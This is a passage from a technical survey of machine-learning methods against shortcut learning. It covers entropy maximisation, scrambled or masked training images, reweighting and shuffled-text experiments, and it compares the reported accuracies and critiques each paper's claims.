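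On Waterbirds, scores based on the network's internal features helped far more with unrelated images than with empty landscapes. At 70%, a detector using the top-class probability accepted 74.7% of empty landscapes and 47.5% of unrelated images. With two classes, top-class probability and predictive entropy rank inputs in the same order, so a detector using entropy would have produced the same results. A detector using correlations among the internal features accepted 58.3% of the landscapes and 0.65% of the unrelated images.

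Ming and colleagues trained these networks with ERM. Whether outlier exposure would also weaken the shortcut should depend on the outliers. In the two-feature example, an image of an empty lake corresponds to an input with the core feature set to 0, and the entropy term shrinks the shortcut weight on such inputs. An image of a house number corresponds to an input with both features set to 0, for which the term changes neither weight.

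### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C keeps the familiar classes but lowers the image quality by adding noise, blur and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 test images. Setlur and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, with the same settings as in their other experiments, and tested them on this set. RCAD and ME-ADA both consistently beat ERM, by around 25 percentage points on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur. Neither was systematically better than the other, but Setlur and colleagues say that ME-ADA needed twice as much computation as RCAD. Elsewhere they say it needed five times as much.

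A gain of 25 points is far larger than any RCAD achieved on clean images, but ME-ADA, which has the opposite target on its altered images, gained about as much. The gain is therefore more likely to come from something the methods share, such as training on images altered along the loss gradient. The comparison also leaves out mixup and label smoothing, so we can't tell how much of the gain a simpler method would bring. Mixup, for example, improved accuracy on corrupted images in the experiments on boundary thickness.

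A network that is accurate on corrupted images can also still rely on shortcuts, because corruption damages the object and the background together and leaves each object with its original background. For the two-feature example, the next table compares a classifier that uses only the core feature with one that uses only the shortcut.

| Test data | Follows core feature | Follows shortcut |
|---|---|---|
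| Clean | 90% | 95% |
| Corruption reverses each feature in 20% of images | 74% | 77% |
| Corruption reverses the core feature in 30% and the shortcut in 5% | 66% | 90.5% |
| Clean, but the shortcut agrees with the label only 5% of the time | 90% | 5% |

In the third row, relying on the shortcut clearly helps. A heavy blur could create this situation in practice, since it hides the shape of a beak but leaves the water blue. The problem with relying on the shortcut appears only in the last row, where the relationship between shortcut and label changes.

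### When lowering entropy removes a spurious feature

RCAD's theorem appears to contradict the work it builds on. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising entropy removes spurious features. Setlur and colleagues use the same linear setting, and both theorems replace entropy with exp(−|w · x|). Both conclude that the spurious weights shrink towards zero, even though RCAD raises entropy.

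The positions of the inputs explain this result. Let μ be the core feature's contribution to the score w · x. The spurious features add a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and σ shrinks as their weights do. The table gives the average of exp(−|w · x|) for several values of μ and σ.

| Core contribution μ | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
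| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the core feature places the input far from the boundary. The curve exp(−|t|) is convex on either side of zero, so random variation raises its average there. The average is lowest when σ is 0, so minimising entropy shrinks the spurious weights. In the first row, the core feature contributes nothing and the input lies on the boundary, at the peak of the curve. Any variation lowers the average, so maximising entropy shrinks the spurious weights and minimising it enlarges them.

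Chen and colleagues assume unaltered inputs, like those in the table's last row, in which the core feature separates the classes well. They also assume that the initial classifier already relies on that feature and makes little use of the spurious ones. RCAD's large step moves inputs towards the first row by cancelling most of the core feature's contribution. The table explains only part of RCAD's proof, which also relies on the step growing with the weights, but it does show why the results are compatible. Maximising entropy on Chen and colleagues' unaltered inputs would strengthen the spurious features.

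Chen and colleagues also have information that RCAD lacks. Their labelled training data contain a shortcut. To remove it, they minimise entropy on unlabelled data from a target population where that feature is independent of the label. RCAD makes its altered images from the training set, where the shortcut still correlates with the label.

The method was tested on faces and on coloured handwritten digits. In the face dataset, hair colour predicted gender perfectly in the training data but not in the target data. For the digits, colour matched the class with a set probability in the training data and was unrelated to it in the target data. The table gives accuracy on the target data.

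| Task | Before minimising entropy | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, with hair colour as the shortcut | 81% | 88% |
| Two groups of digits | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, colour matches in 95% of training images | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, colour matches in 97% of training images | 72% | 67% |

The last two rows support the explanation. When the shortcut was slightly stronger, the initial classifier was worse, and minimising entropy lowered accuracy by five points instead of raising it by nine. For the two groups of digits, Chen and colleagues also examined individual images. On more than 90% of them, the average prediction over different colours kept its sign and became more confident, and the prediction varied less with colour.

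Entropy minimisation is closely related to pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions as if they were correct labels. Chen and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent in their setting if the model relabels the data after every update. An initial bias can then reinforce itself. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues likewise warn in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* that errors in pseudo-labels can accumulate over successive rounds, especially when the shift is large.

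### Lowering entropy at test time

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, minimises prediction entropy after deployment. It adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers to make predictions on batches of unlabelled test inputs more confident, and it does not need the original training data. Because it starts from the features the network already uses, it depends on the quality of the initial classifier.

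Some later methods adapt only on test inputs with low entropy, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often right. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that a confident prediction may come from a shortcut. In the two-feature classifier, the ERM weights are 2.20 for the core feature and 2.94 for the shortcut. An input that contains only the shortcut gets a confidence of 95% and an entropy of 0.20, while one that contains only the core feature gets 90% and 0.33. Selecting for low entropy therefore favours the shortcut.

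Their method, DeYO, adds a second test, which destroys the object's shape, for example by shuffling image patches, and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. In the example, removing the core feature leaves the shortcut-only prediction at 95% and lowers the other from 90% to 50%. DeYO adapts on inputs with low entropy and a large fall, so it would choose the second input. It alters images in much the same way as entropy maximisation, but uses the altered images to select inputs, not to train the model to be unsure about them.

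### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to train several models that rely on different features. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces D-BAT, which trains models to predict the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with one another on unlabelled out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Suppose the OOD data include waterbirds on land, and the first model classifies them as landbirds because it relies on the background. A second model can disagree and still fit most of the training set by using the shape of the bird.

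Entropy maximisation would have a weaker effect on the same images. When the two features point to different labels, the logit gap is the difference between their weights, and the entropy is highest when the weights are equal. The entropy term would therefore push the model towards equal weights, while disagreement would push the second model further, until the core feature determined the prediction. For an image of an empty lake, uncertainty is the better target, because disagreement would teach the second model that water indicates a landbird, which is also wrong.

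*Agree to Disagree* reports that D-BAT can clearly reduce shortcut learning, but that a bad choice of OOD data can introduce a new shortcut. If the training and OOD data are easy to tell apart, the second model can learn to recognise which set an image comes from and disagree with the first model only on the OOD set, without learning a different feature for the task. Noise-distorted outliers failed for the same reason in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments.

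*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, which uses one network with several output layers. DivDis trains all the layers on the labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled target data as statistically independent as possible. It then chooses among them using a small amount of extra information, such as a few labels from the target data. The extra information is needed because disagreement between two models does not show which one uses the core feature.

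### Entropy inside the network

Recent work on corrupted images often uses "entropy" to describe a network's internal features. *Feature Collapse Under Corruption* (ICML 2026) reports that noise, blur and similar corruptions often push the internal feature space into a high-entropy state, where predictions depend on a few fragile features. The proposed remedy, Dem-HEC, generates high-entropy samples within a limited distance of each image and fine-tunes the network on them with the original labels. A saved copy of the network serves as a teacher to keep predictions stable.

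This resembles ME-ADA more than RCAD, because the network learns to classify the high-entropy samples correctly. The paper reports that several types of network became more accurate on corrupted images without losing accuracy on clean ones. Its diagnosis concerns internal features, so it is not evidence against high predictive entropy on perturbed inputs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes a related decline, though it does not measure entropy. When a ResNet-18 processes images with Gaussian noise or fog, the share of features that remain robust falls from the early layers to the deeper ones.

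Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Differentiable Entropy Regularization*, lower a third kind of entropy. They assign each internal representation softly to a set of learned cluster centres and average these assignments over all the representations. If p_j is the resulting share of cluster j, the penalty is

−Σ_j p_j log p_j

This measure is low when a few clusters contain most of the representations. Its formula looks like the one for predictive entropy, but the measure describes a whole set of representations, and the clusters need not correspond to classes.

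The penalty's main purpose is to make computation faster, but Akter and colleagues also report that it reduced mean corruption error on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, from 55.4 to 48.7. They say it beat penalties on predictive entropy at the same clean accuracy. The next table shows which entropy each method changes and how.

| Method | Which entropy | How the method changes it |
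|---|---|---|
| RCAD | Of one prediction | Training raises it on altered images |
| ME-ADA and EntProp | Of one prediction | Altering the image raises it; training then uses the original label |
| Chen and colleagues, Tent | Of one prediction | Training lowers it on unlabelled data |
| Dem-HEC | Of internal features | Altering the image raises it; training then uses the original label |
| Akter and colleagues | Of cluster shares | Training lowers it |

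## Images with the object scrambled or removed

RCAD uses the model's own gradient to choose what to remove from an image. With photographs, people often know roughly where the object is, so they can make that choice themselves. For example, if a photograph shows a waterbird in front of a lake, they can remove the bird and train the model to give a uniform prediction on the empty lake, or replace the lake and train the model to keep the label "waterbird". Both should weaken the link between water and the label. Swapping the two targets would teach the model to associate water with "waterbird" in the first case and to ignore birds in the second.

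The training data alone cannot determine which part of an image is the shortcut. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves this for families of distributions that differ only in how the spurious feature relates to the label. For any learning algorithm, there is a family in which one predictor reaches 90% accuracy on every member, but the algorithm, trained on one member, does no better than chance on another. The proof constructs two families that share a training distribution but need opposite predictors. Someone therefore has to supply extra information about which part is the shortcut, and choosing how to alter the images is one way to do so.

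| Method | What the alteration removes | Target for the altered image | Annotation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based negative augmentation | Arrangement of the parts | Uniform, or far from the original prediction | None |
| Object removal | Object | Any class except the original | Box around each object |
| Background shuffling | Arrangement of the background | Original label | Outline of each object |
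| Reweighting with a biased model | Arrangement of the parts, or the object | Original label, for a separate model | None for scrambling |
| Masking the most used region | Region that most affects the prediction | Original label | None |
| Perturbing a marked region | Content of the irrelevant region | Original label | Mask of that region |
| Learned alteration | Whatever the classifier recognises | Original label | None |
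| Counterfactual images | Evidence for the original class | The new, wrong class | None |

### Scrambled patches

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into small squares, or patches, and combines information from all of them to predict a class. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, tested how much these networks depend on the arrangement of the patches. They altered images in three ways:

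- **Shuffle.** Move the patches to random positions.
- **Rotate.** Turn each patch independently by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- **Infill.** Cover the centre of the image with patches from its border.

People can rarely recognise the resulting images. When Qin and colleagues shuffled squares of 32 by 32 pixels, a ViT still gave the original class for 57.8% of images, compared with 84.1% for unaltered images and 0.1% for random guessing. The ViT divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so this shuffling left each patch intact. Shuffling squares of 24 by 24 pixels cut across the patches, and accuracy fell to 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network reached 9.2%.

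Qin and colleagues tested whether the surviving features cause problems by training a ViT only on shuffled images with their original labels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it reached 79.1%, about five points below the normal network. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes, it scored 17 points below the normal network, losing nearly half of that network's accuracy. The features that survive shuffling therefore behave like shortcuts that predict the label well in photographs but much less well in drawings.

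Patch-based negative augmentation adds a loss on the altered images to the ordinary cross-entropy, with λ between 0.5 and 1.5. One version is the uniform-target loss. The other, the ℓ2 loss, increases the distance between the two predictions:

−‖p(x) − p(x̃)‖₂

The ℓ2 loss is lowest when the model confidently assigns the scrambled image x̃ to a different class from x, so it does not train the model to be unsure. The loss falls as the distance between the predictions on x and x̃ grows. If the model has 1,000 classes and is certain about x, a uniform prediction on x̃ gives a distance of 1.00, but certainty about another class gives 1.41.

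The table shows accuracy in per cent for a ViT. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and ImageNet-C contains images with noise, blur and other corruptions. Rand-Augment and AugMix are standard methods that alter training images without changing their labels.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
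| + rotated patches, uniform | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| + rotated patches, ℓ2 | 77.8 | 6.7 | 51.6 | 21.0 |
| Rand-Augment | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| + shuffled patches, uniform | 79.3 | 7.7 | 56.2 | 23.4 |
| + rotated patches, uniform | 79.3 | 8.1 | 56.4 | 23.8 |
| + infilled patches, uniform | 79.2 | 7.8 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| AugMix | 78.8 | 7.7 | 57.8 | 24.9 |
| + rotated patches, uniform | 79.1 | 8.2 | 58.5 | 25.7 |
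| + rotated patches, ℓ2 | 79.0 | 8.3 | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| Rand-Augment, larger pretraining set | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| + shuffled patches, uniform | 84.5 | 29.9 | 67.7 | 38.9 |
| + shuffled patches, ℓ2 | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

The gains are consistent but small. Qin and colleagues made seven comparisons for each loss with this network and the smaller pretraining set. On average, the uniform target added 0.5 points on ImageNet-A, 1.0 on ImageNet-C and 0.8 on ImageNet-R, while the ℓ2 loss added 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. The ℓ2 loss favours confident mistakes but still brought more than half of the benefit, so a flat prediction on x̃ is probably not essential. It may be enough to stop the model from giving the scrambled image its original class.

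Qin and colleagues repeated only the comparison with the larger pretraining set, using four runs. The gains from the ℓ2 loss in that comparison were well above the variation between runs. They also checked whether the method helps merely because it processes twice as many images per batch. Doubling the standard network's batch size lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 77.6% to 76.0%, which rules out a simple benefit from larger batches. However, the test did not isolate batch size, because they kept the number of passes through the data fixed and so halved the number of weight updates.

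The networks' accuracy on scrambled images fell close to chance, but their behaviour on intact images changed much less. Qin and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and counted how often the network chose the texture class when it chose either. Training on rotated patches with a uniform target lowered this share from 71.7% to 66.5%. A network can apparently learn to be unsure about scrambled images and still use most of the same texture cues in intact ones, as the two-feature example suggested.

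Scrambling also relies on the assumption that texture is dispensable for the task. It destroys shape but preserves texture and colour, so the loss discourages the classifier from relying on texture. For classifying fabrics or types of stone, texture is the core feature, and the same training would weaken the classifier's use of it.

### Cutting out the object

If each object has a bounding box, the alteration can be more precise. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, replaced the contents of the box with grey, noise, shuffled pixels, repeated pieces of background or a background produced by a generative network. They removed the whole box because a hole with the object's outline would still reveal its shape.

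They compared three losses for the remaining background. The first was the divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which equals the uniform-target loss up to a constant. It "worked poorly for removing the spurious correlations". The second used a uniform target over all classes except the original one. The third, which worked best, penalises only the original class y:

−log(1 − p(y | x̃))

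The gradients may explain this. For the chosen loss, the gradient on the original class's logit is p(y | x̃), while for the uniform target it is p(y | x̃) − 1/K. With nine classes, the uniform target's gradient on this logit is zero once the class has a probability of 1/9. The chosen loss still has a gradient of 0.11 at that point and keeps lowering the logit. The background then starts to count as evidence against the class it usually accompanies, which can offset more of what the model learns from ordinary images. With only two classes, though, evidence against "waterbird" is evidence for "landbird", so the model would learn that an empty lake indicates a landbird.

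Chang and colleagues also tested the opposite rule by shuffling the pixels of the background and keeping the label. The next table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. The test images in the last three columns show each object on a new background.

| Training | Original images | Background from same class | Background from random other class | Background from next class |
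|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Object replaced by painted background | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Object replaced by repeated background | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Background shuffled, label kept | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| Painted background and shuffled background | 81.2 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 |

Replacing the object with a painted background lowered accuracy where the background helps and raised it where the background misleads, as one would expect from weakening a shortcut. Shuffling the background raised accuracy everywhere, and Chang and colleagues suggest this is because it gives the network more images of the objects to learn from.

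Accuracy therefore doesn't show which method reduces reliance on the background more. Chang and colleagues measured this reliance directly by comparing predictions for the same object on its original background and on one from the next class. With ERM, the new background raised the probability of the next class by 10.1 percentage points. The increase was 9.2 points with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with object removal, and 6.8 with both methods plus a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the object. Object removal thus reduced reliance on the background more than shuffling did, although shuffling led to higher accuracy.

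The choice of filling matters a lot. Filling the object's place with repeated background lowered accuracy by 12 points when the new background came from the object's own class. This is probably because the network learnt to reject the correct class when it detected repetition, and the test images also have backgrounds made of repeated pieces behind real objects.

### Scrambled images as a guide to reweighting

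Puli and colleagues use altered images in a way that avoids this problem. They train a separate, biased model to predict the original labels from images in which they have destroyed the core feature, for example by shuffling patches or filtering out some frequencies. If the biased model does better than chance, it must be using spurious features. They then use its predictions to weight the unaltered images when training the final model. The final model isn't trained on altered images, so it can't lower its loss by learning to detect the alterations.

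One version gives each training image the weight

p(y) / p(y | T(x))

where T(x) is the altered image, p(y) is the share of the class in the training set, and p(y | T(x)) is the biased model's probability for the correct label. The table shows the weights for Waterbirds, calculated from its image counts for an ideal biased model that uses only the background.

| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
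|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

After weighting, waterbirds make up 23% of the total on both land and water, so the background no longer predicts the label. But 56 images now carry about three quarters of the weight of all waterbirds. If the network memorises these images, as the ERM network did earlier, their loss is close to zero and even a large weight has little effect.

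The formula also implies that the alteration, T, can remove too little or too much. If T leaves the image intact, an ideal biased model also uses the core feature, and the weights make the label independent of everything in the image. If T erases the whole image, every weight is 1 and the method becomes ERM.

Puli and colleagues formally require that, once the spurious feature is known, the altered image contain no further information about the core feature, and that it preserve all the information the spurious feature gives about the label. If both conditions hold, the weighted data have exactly the distribution in which the label and spurious feature are independent. If the biased model's probabilities differ from the ideal ones by a root-mean-square error of ε, the distance between the two distributions is at most mε. Because m is large when some labels have very low probabilities, strong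 shortcuts require a very accurate biased model. For the Waterbirds calculation, m is about 26, so an error of only 0.01 allows a distance of 0.26 on a scale that ends at 2.

Puli and colleagues report that four existing methods guided by such biased models outperformed ERM on Waterbirds, chest X-rays and a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Three of the four did about as well as they did with annotations of the spurious feature. The fourth, which normally treats an ERM model's errors as a sign of the shortcut, improved when a model trained on altered images replaced the ERM model.

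### Masking a region and keeping the label

*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach and removes the suspected shortcut, which it assumes lies in the region a trained network uses most. It trains a network with ERM, maps how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction, and masks the parts whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the image's average. It then trains the network on the masked images with their original labels, which forces the network to find other evidence. This training is limited to one pass at a low learning rate, because longer or faster training makes the network forget what it learnt first. The network therefore learns additional features but may still use the shortcut.

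To test MaskTune, Taghanaki and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes and put a small blue square on 99% of the training images from one class. In the test set, the square appeared only on the other class. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for masking random regions. With two coloured squares, one round of masking was not enough, because the network could switch to the second square after the first was masked.

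| Rounds of masking | Masks accumulate | Each mask applied alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 24.9% |

MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0% on photographs of faces, where hair colour is the label and gender is the shortcut. Average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%.

MaskTune can also strengthen a shortcut. If the network already relies mainly on the bird, MaskTune covers the bird and trains the network to predict "waterbird" from the lake that remains. Object removal produces the same picture but trains the network to be uncertain about it. On ImageNet, where the shortcuts are mostly unknown, MaskTune lowered overall accuracy from 78.9% to 78.2%, although some classes gained more than 30 points.

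Masks drawn by people reduce the risk of covering the wrong region. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues use them to mark the irrelevant part of each training image. They search for the change to that part which most increases the loss, and train the network to keep the original label despite the change. This raised worst-group accuracy from 54.8% to 78.5% for diseased plant leaves, and from 55.9% to 64.4% for skin lesions, where a coloured patch appears only with harmless lesions.

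The approach becomes less reliable as the irrelevant region grows, because a search cannot cover all the ways to change it. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which D irrelevant features all copy the answer and one relevant feature contains noise with variance 1/K. Training with random perturbations of the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K). When K is 10, this weight falls from 0.91 for one irrelevant feature to 0.09 for a hundred. In a dataset where half of every image was a decoy, perturbations alone raised worst-group accuracy from 10.5% to 51.4%. Adding a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the decoy raised it to 95.8%. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the masks is laborious.

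### Shortcuts that overlap with the object

Cutting out or masking a region works only if the object and the shortcut are in different places. If the shortcut is the object's own colour or texture, removing the object removes both, so training towards a uniform target on the altered image does little to directly discourage the network from using the shortcut. Keeping the original label is no better, because the network can then learn only from whatever else is in the picture. Taghanaki and colleagues mention a related case, in which a camera or medical scanner shifts all the pixel values slightly, so a mask would have to cover the whole image to hide the shortcut.

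Shuffling patches can separate shape from texture even when they overlap, but someone has to know that texture is the problem. Entropic adversarial data augmentation avoids this requirement by learning how to alter the image. It trains an encoder–decoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to maximise a classifier's prediction entropy, while a second objective preserves as much of the original content as possible. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, removing that shortcut is the smallest change that makes its prediction uncertain. The rest of the image stays intact, so the altered image can keep its label.

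Whereas RCAD trains the classifier to have high entropy on perturbed images, here the encoder–decoder raises entropy to locate and remove the features the classifier uses, and the classifier is then trained to predict the original label without them. Unlike reweighting, the method doesn't need examples that contradict the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. But it has the same weakness as MaskTune. If the classifier relies on the core feature, the encoder–decoder will remove that feature, and training on the original label will then encourage the classifier to use what remains.

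Another approach is to add evidence for a different class instead of removing a feature. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* changes an image until a classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class, while keeping the changes few and the result similar to real images of that class. A new network then trains on the altered images with the wrong labels. The paper chooses the target classes at random, so the original content of an image should not predict its new label, and the network has to learn from the changes. If these changes consist of bird features and not water or forest, the network learns to recognise birds and can classify unaltered images correctly, despite having trained only on altered ones.

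The effect of this training depends crucially on the quality of the changes. On Waterbirds, networks trained in this way on ordinary adversarial perturbations had a worst-group accuracy of 56.6% or 61.7%, depending on the attack, compared with 65.0% for standard training and 76.1% for plausible counterfactuals. The paper gives the improvement over standard training as 12%, but in these figures it is 11.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.5%. On a second dataset, in which big dogs usually appear outdoors and small dogs indoors, the paper claims an advantage over other perturbations but not over standard training.

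### Shortcuts in the network's features

A shortcut can also be removed after the network has turned the image into internal features. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for images of different classes that the network assigns to the same class. It trains a detector to extract the shared features that lead to this prediction. For example, images of landbirds and waterbirds that the network classifies as "waterbird" may share features of water. These features need not correspond to a separate region of the image.

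ShortcutProbe then retrains only the last layer of the network, by minimising

λ L_ori / L_spu

where L_ori is the loss on the full features and L_spu is the loss when the layer receives only the detected shortcut. A low value requires correct answers from the full features and wrong ones from the shortcut. This differs from entropy maximisation, because the loss on the shortcut keeps growing after the prediction has passed the uniform distribution. As L_ori approaches zero, however, the pressure to raise L_spu disappears as well. Zheng and colleagues describe λ as controlling the strength of the regularisation, but in this formula it multiplies the whole ratio. It can change the size of the training steps but not the solution that minimises the loss.

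The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the three methods whose papers report it, each with the ERM result from the same paper.

| Method | ERM | Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskTune, corrected images | 80.8 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 80.3 | 90.8 | 10.5 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 65.0 | 76.1 | 11.1 |

None of these methods trains for uniform predictions, so the table provides no direct evidence about entropy maximisation. The ERM results also differ between papers by more than any method improved on ERM. The network trained on plausible counterfactuals performed worse than ERM did in the other two papers. Taghanaki and colleagues corrected mislabelled birds and removed images with extra birds, and they attribute their ERM result of 80.8%, up from the published 60%, to these corrections. But Zheng and colleagues, who describe no such corrections,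 obtained almost the same result with ERM, so differences in training can evidently matter as much as the labels.

The shortcut loss may also contribute little to ShortcutProbe's gain on Waterbirds. Zheng and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A simpler method that retrained the last layer on the same images reached 90.3%, and the difference between the two methods was well within the variation between runs. When they used training images instead, ShortcutProbe hardly improved on ERM. The shortcut loss had a clearer benefit on the face photographs, where ShortcutProbe reached 83.4% and the simpler method reached 72.2%. Even there, the identity of the detected shortcut may not explain the whole gain, because a randomly initialised detector also improved worst-group accuracy in a separate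 test on chest X-rays.

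## Text with words deleted or shuffled

Deleting or reordering words can make a text meaningless to people but barely change a language model's prediction. Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers trained models to make less confident predictions on such texts by maximising prediction entropy. The models' accuracy on ordinary text changed little, but none of the groups tested whether the models still relied on shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues later trained question-answering models in the same way and tested them on new domains, where the models did no better than before and sometimes much worse.

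### Questions cut to a few words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) developed input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. The procedure repeatedly deletes the word that contributes least to the model's confidence, as estimated from the gradient, as long as the prediction stays the same. By searching over several deletion orders, it finds very short versions of the input.

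They applied it to SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage; SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither; and visual question answering (VQA), where it answers questions about photographs. They shortened only the questions and the second sentence of each SNLI pair.

The shortened inputs had about two words on average. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 80.6 on the original SQuAD questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones.

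Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, maximising entropy on shortened versions of the training examples. The table compares the models before and after fine-tuning. The human scores for SNLI are averages over its three classes.

| Task | Model accuracy | Words left after reduction | Human score on shortened inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.3 → 5.0 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.5 → 2.2 | 47.0 → 48.9 |
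| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

When the shortened inputs are longer than before, the model is changing its prediction after fewer deletions. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The improvement was smaller for SNLI. In one example, the second sentence kept three words instead of one, but confidence only rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

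The choice of words to delete mattered. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths, neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs improved. The models may already have been less confident on the randomly shortened inputs, leaving little overconfidence for the entropy term to correct.

The leftover words seem to reflect patterns in the training data more than the quirks of one network. A model with a different design gave the same label as the original model to 81.3% of the shortened SNLI inputs. Some of these patterns could be shortcuts, because models can often guess SNLI labels from the second sentence alone. But Feng and colleagues wanted to make predictions easier to interpret, and did not test the fine-tuned models for shortcuts or on shifted data.

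### Shuffled sentences and word salad

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) kept all the words but changed their order. They used MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI but draws on more kinds of text. For each example, they made 100 versions in which every word in both sentences changed position. They tested several models, including RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT.

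RoBERTa's accuracy was 90.6% on the original examples, and for 98.7% of examples it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. A model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, so a better measure is how often RoBERTa kept a correct label after shuffling, which averaged 70.7%. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly, and got 58.1% and 37.8% of them right.

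Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa to make high-entropy predictions on one shuffled copy of each training example. The share of MNLI examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 90.5% to 90.8%. A model that gives every shuffled text the same label would score about one third on the first measure, since each label is correct for about a third of the examples. The result therefore suggests that RoBERTa's label no longer depended on what the shuffled text contained, even though Sinha and colleagues saw room for improvement because the share had not approached zero. The share does not directly measure how confident the model was.

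They also tested the model on ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Accuracy changed from 45.6% to 47.0% on the first part, from 27.1% to 25.8% on the second and from 26.8% to 24.3% on the third. With about 750 usable examples in each part, each accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so these results show no clear effect.

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) uses nine methods to make text meaningless. Some sort, reverse or shuffle the words. Others delete or replace the half of the words that matter least to the model's prediction, and one generates ungrammatical text from phrases typical of a label. Crowd workers judged about 95% of the reordered texts incomprehensible, but RoBERTa still kept its original label for 79.4% of MNLI examples when the words of the second sentence were shuffled. Its average confidence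 on meaningless inputs was between 92% and 99%, depending on the dataset.

After three more epochs of training with λ = 0.1, agreement with the original labels fell to about 35% on average, close to chance for three labels. Confidence also fell, but so did accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, from 87.3% to 86.1%. The printed loss adds the entropy instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a misprint because it would make the model more confident.

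Label smoothing barely affected the model's response to meaningless text. Agreement on reordered MNLI examples was 82.4% without it and 81.9% with it. A model can also learn to reject meaningless text by using an extra "invalid" class instead of spreading its probability evenly. When Gupta and colleagues added this class, the model recognised 97.1% of the meaningless MNLI inputs. Entropy maximisation with a confidence threshold recognised 89.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary examples was 0.7 points higher.

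Gupta and colleagues suspected that models respond to incoherent text because they have learnt spurious correlations. They trained a model only on shuffled text, and it reached 97% of the normal model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples. Sinha and colleagues found a similarly small drop in accuracy on MNLI, from 90.6% to 87.7%, but a larger one on the first part of ANLI, from 45.6% to 36.7%. These experiments show that word order is often unnecessary for predicting the label, but not that the remaining features are spurious, since individual words also carry meaning. Neither group repeated the experiment after entropy maximisation, so it is unclear whether entropy maximisation changed which features the models used on ordinary text.

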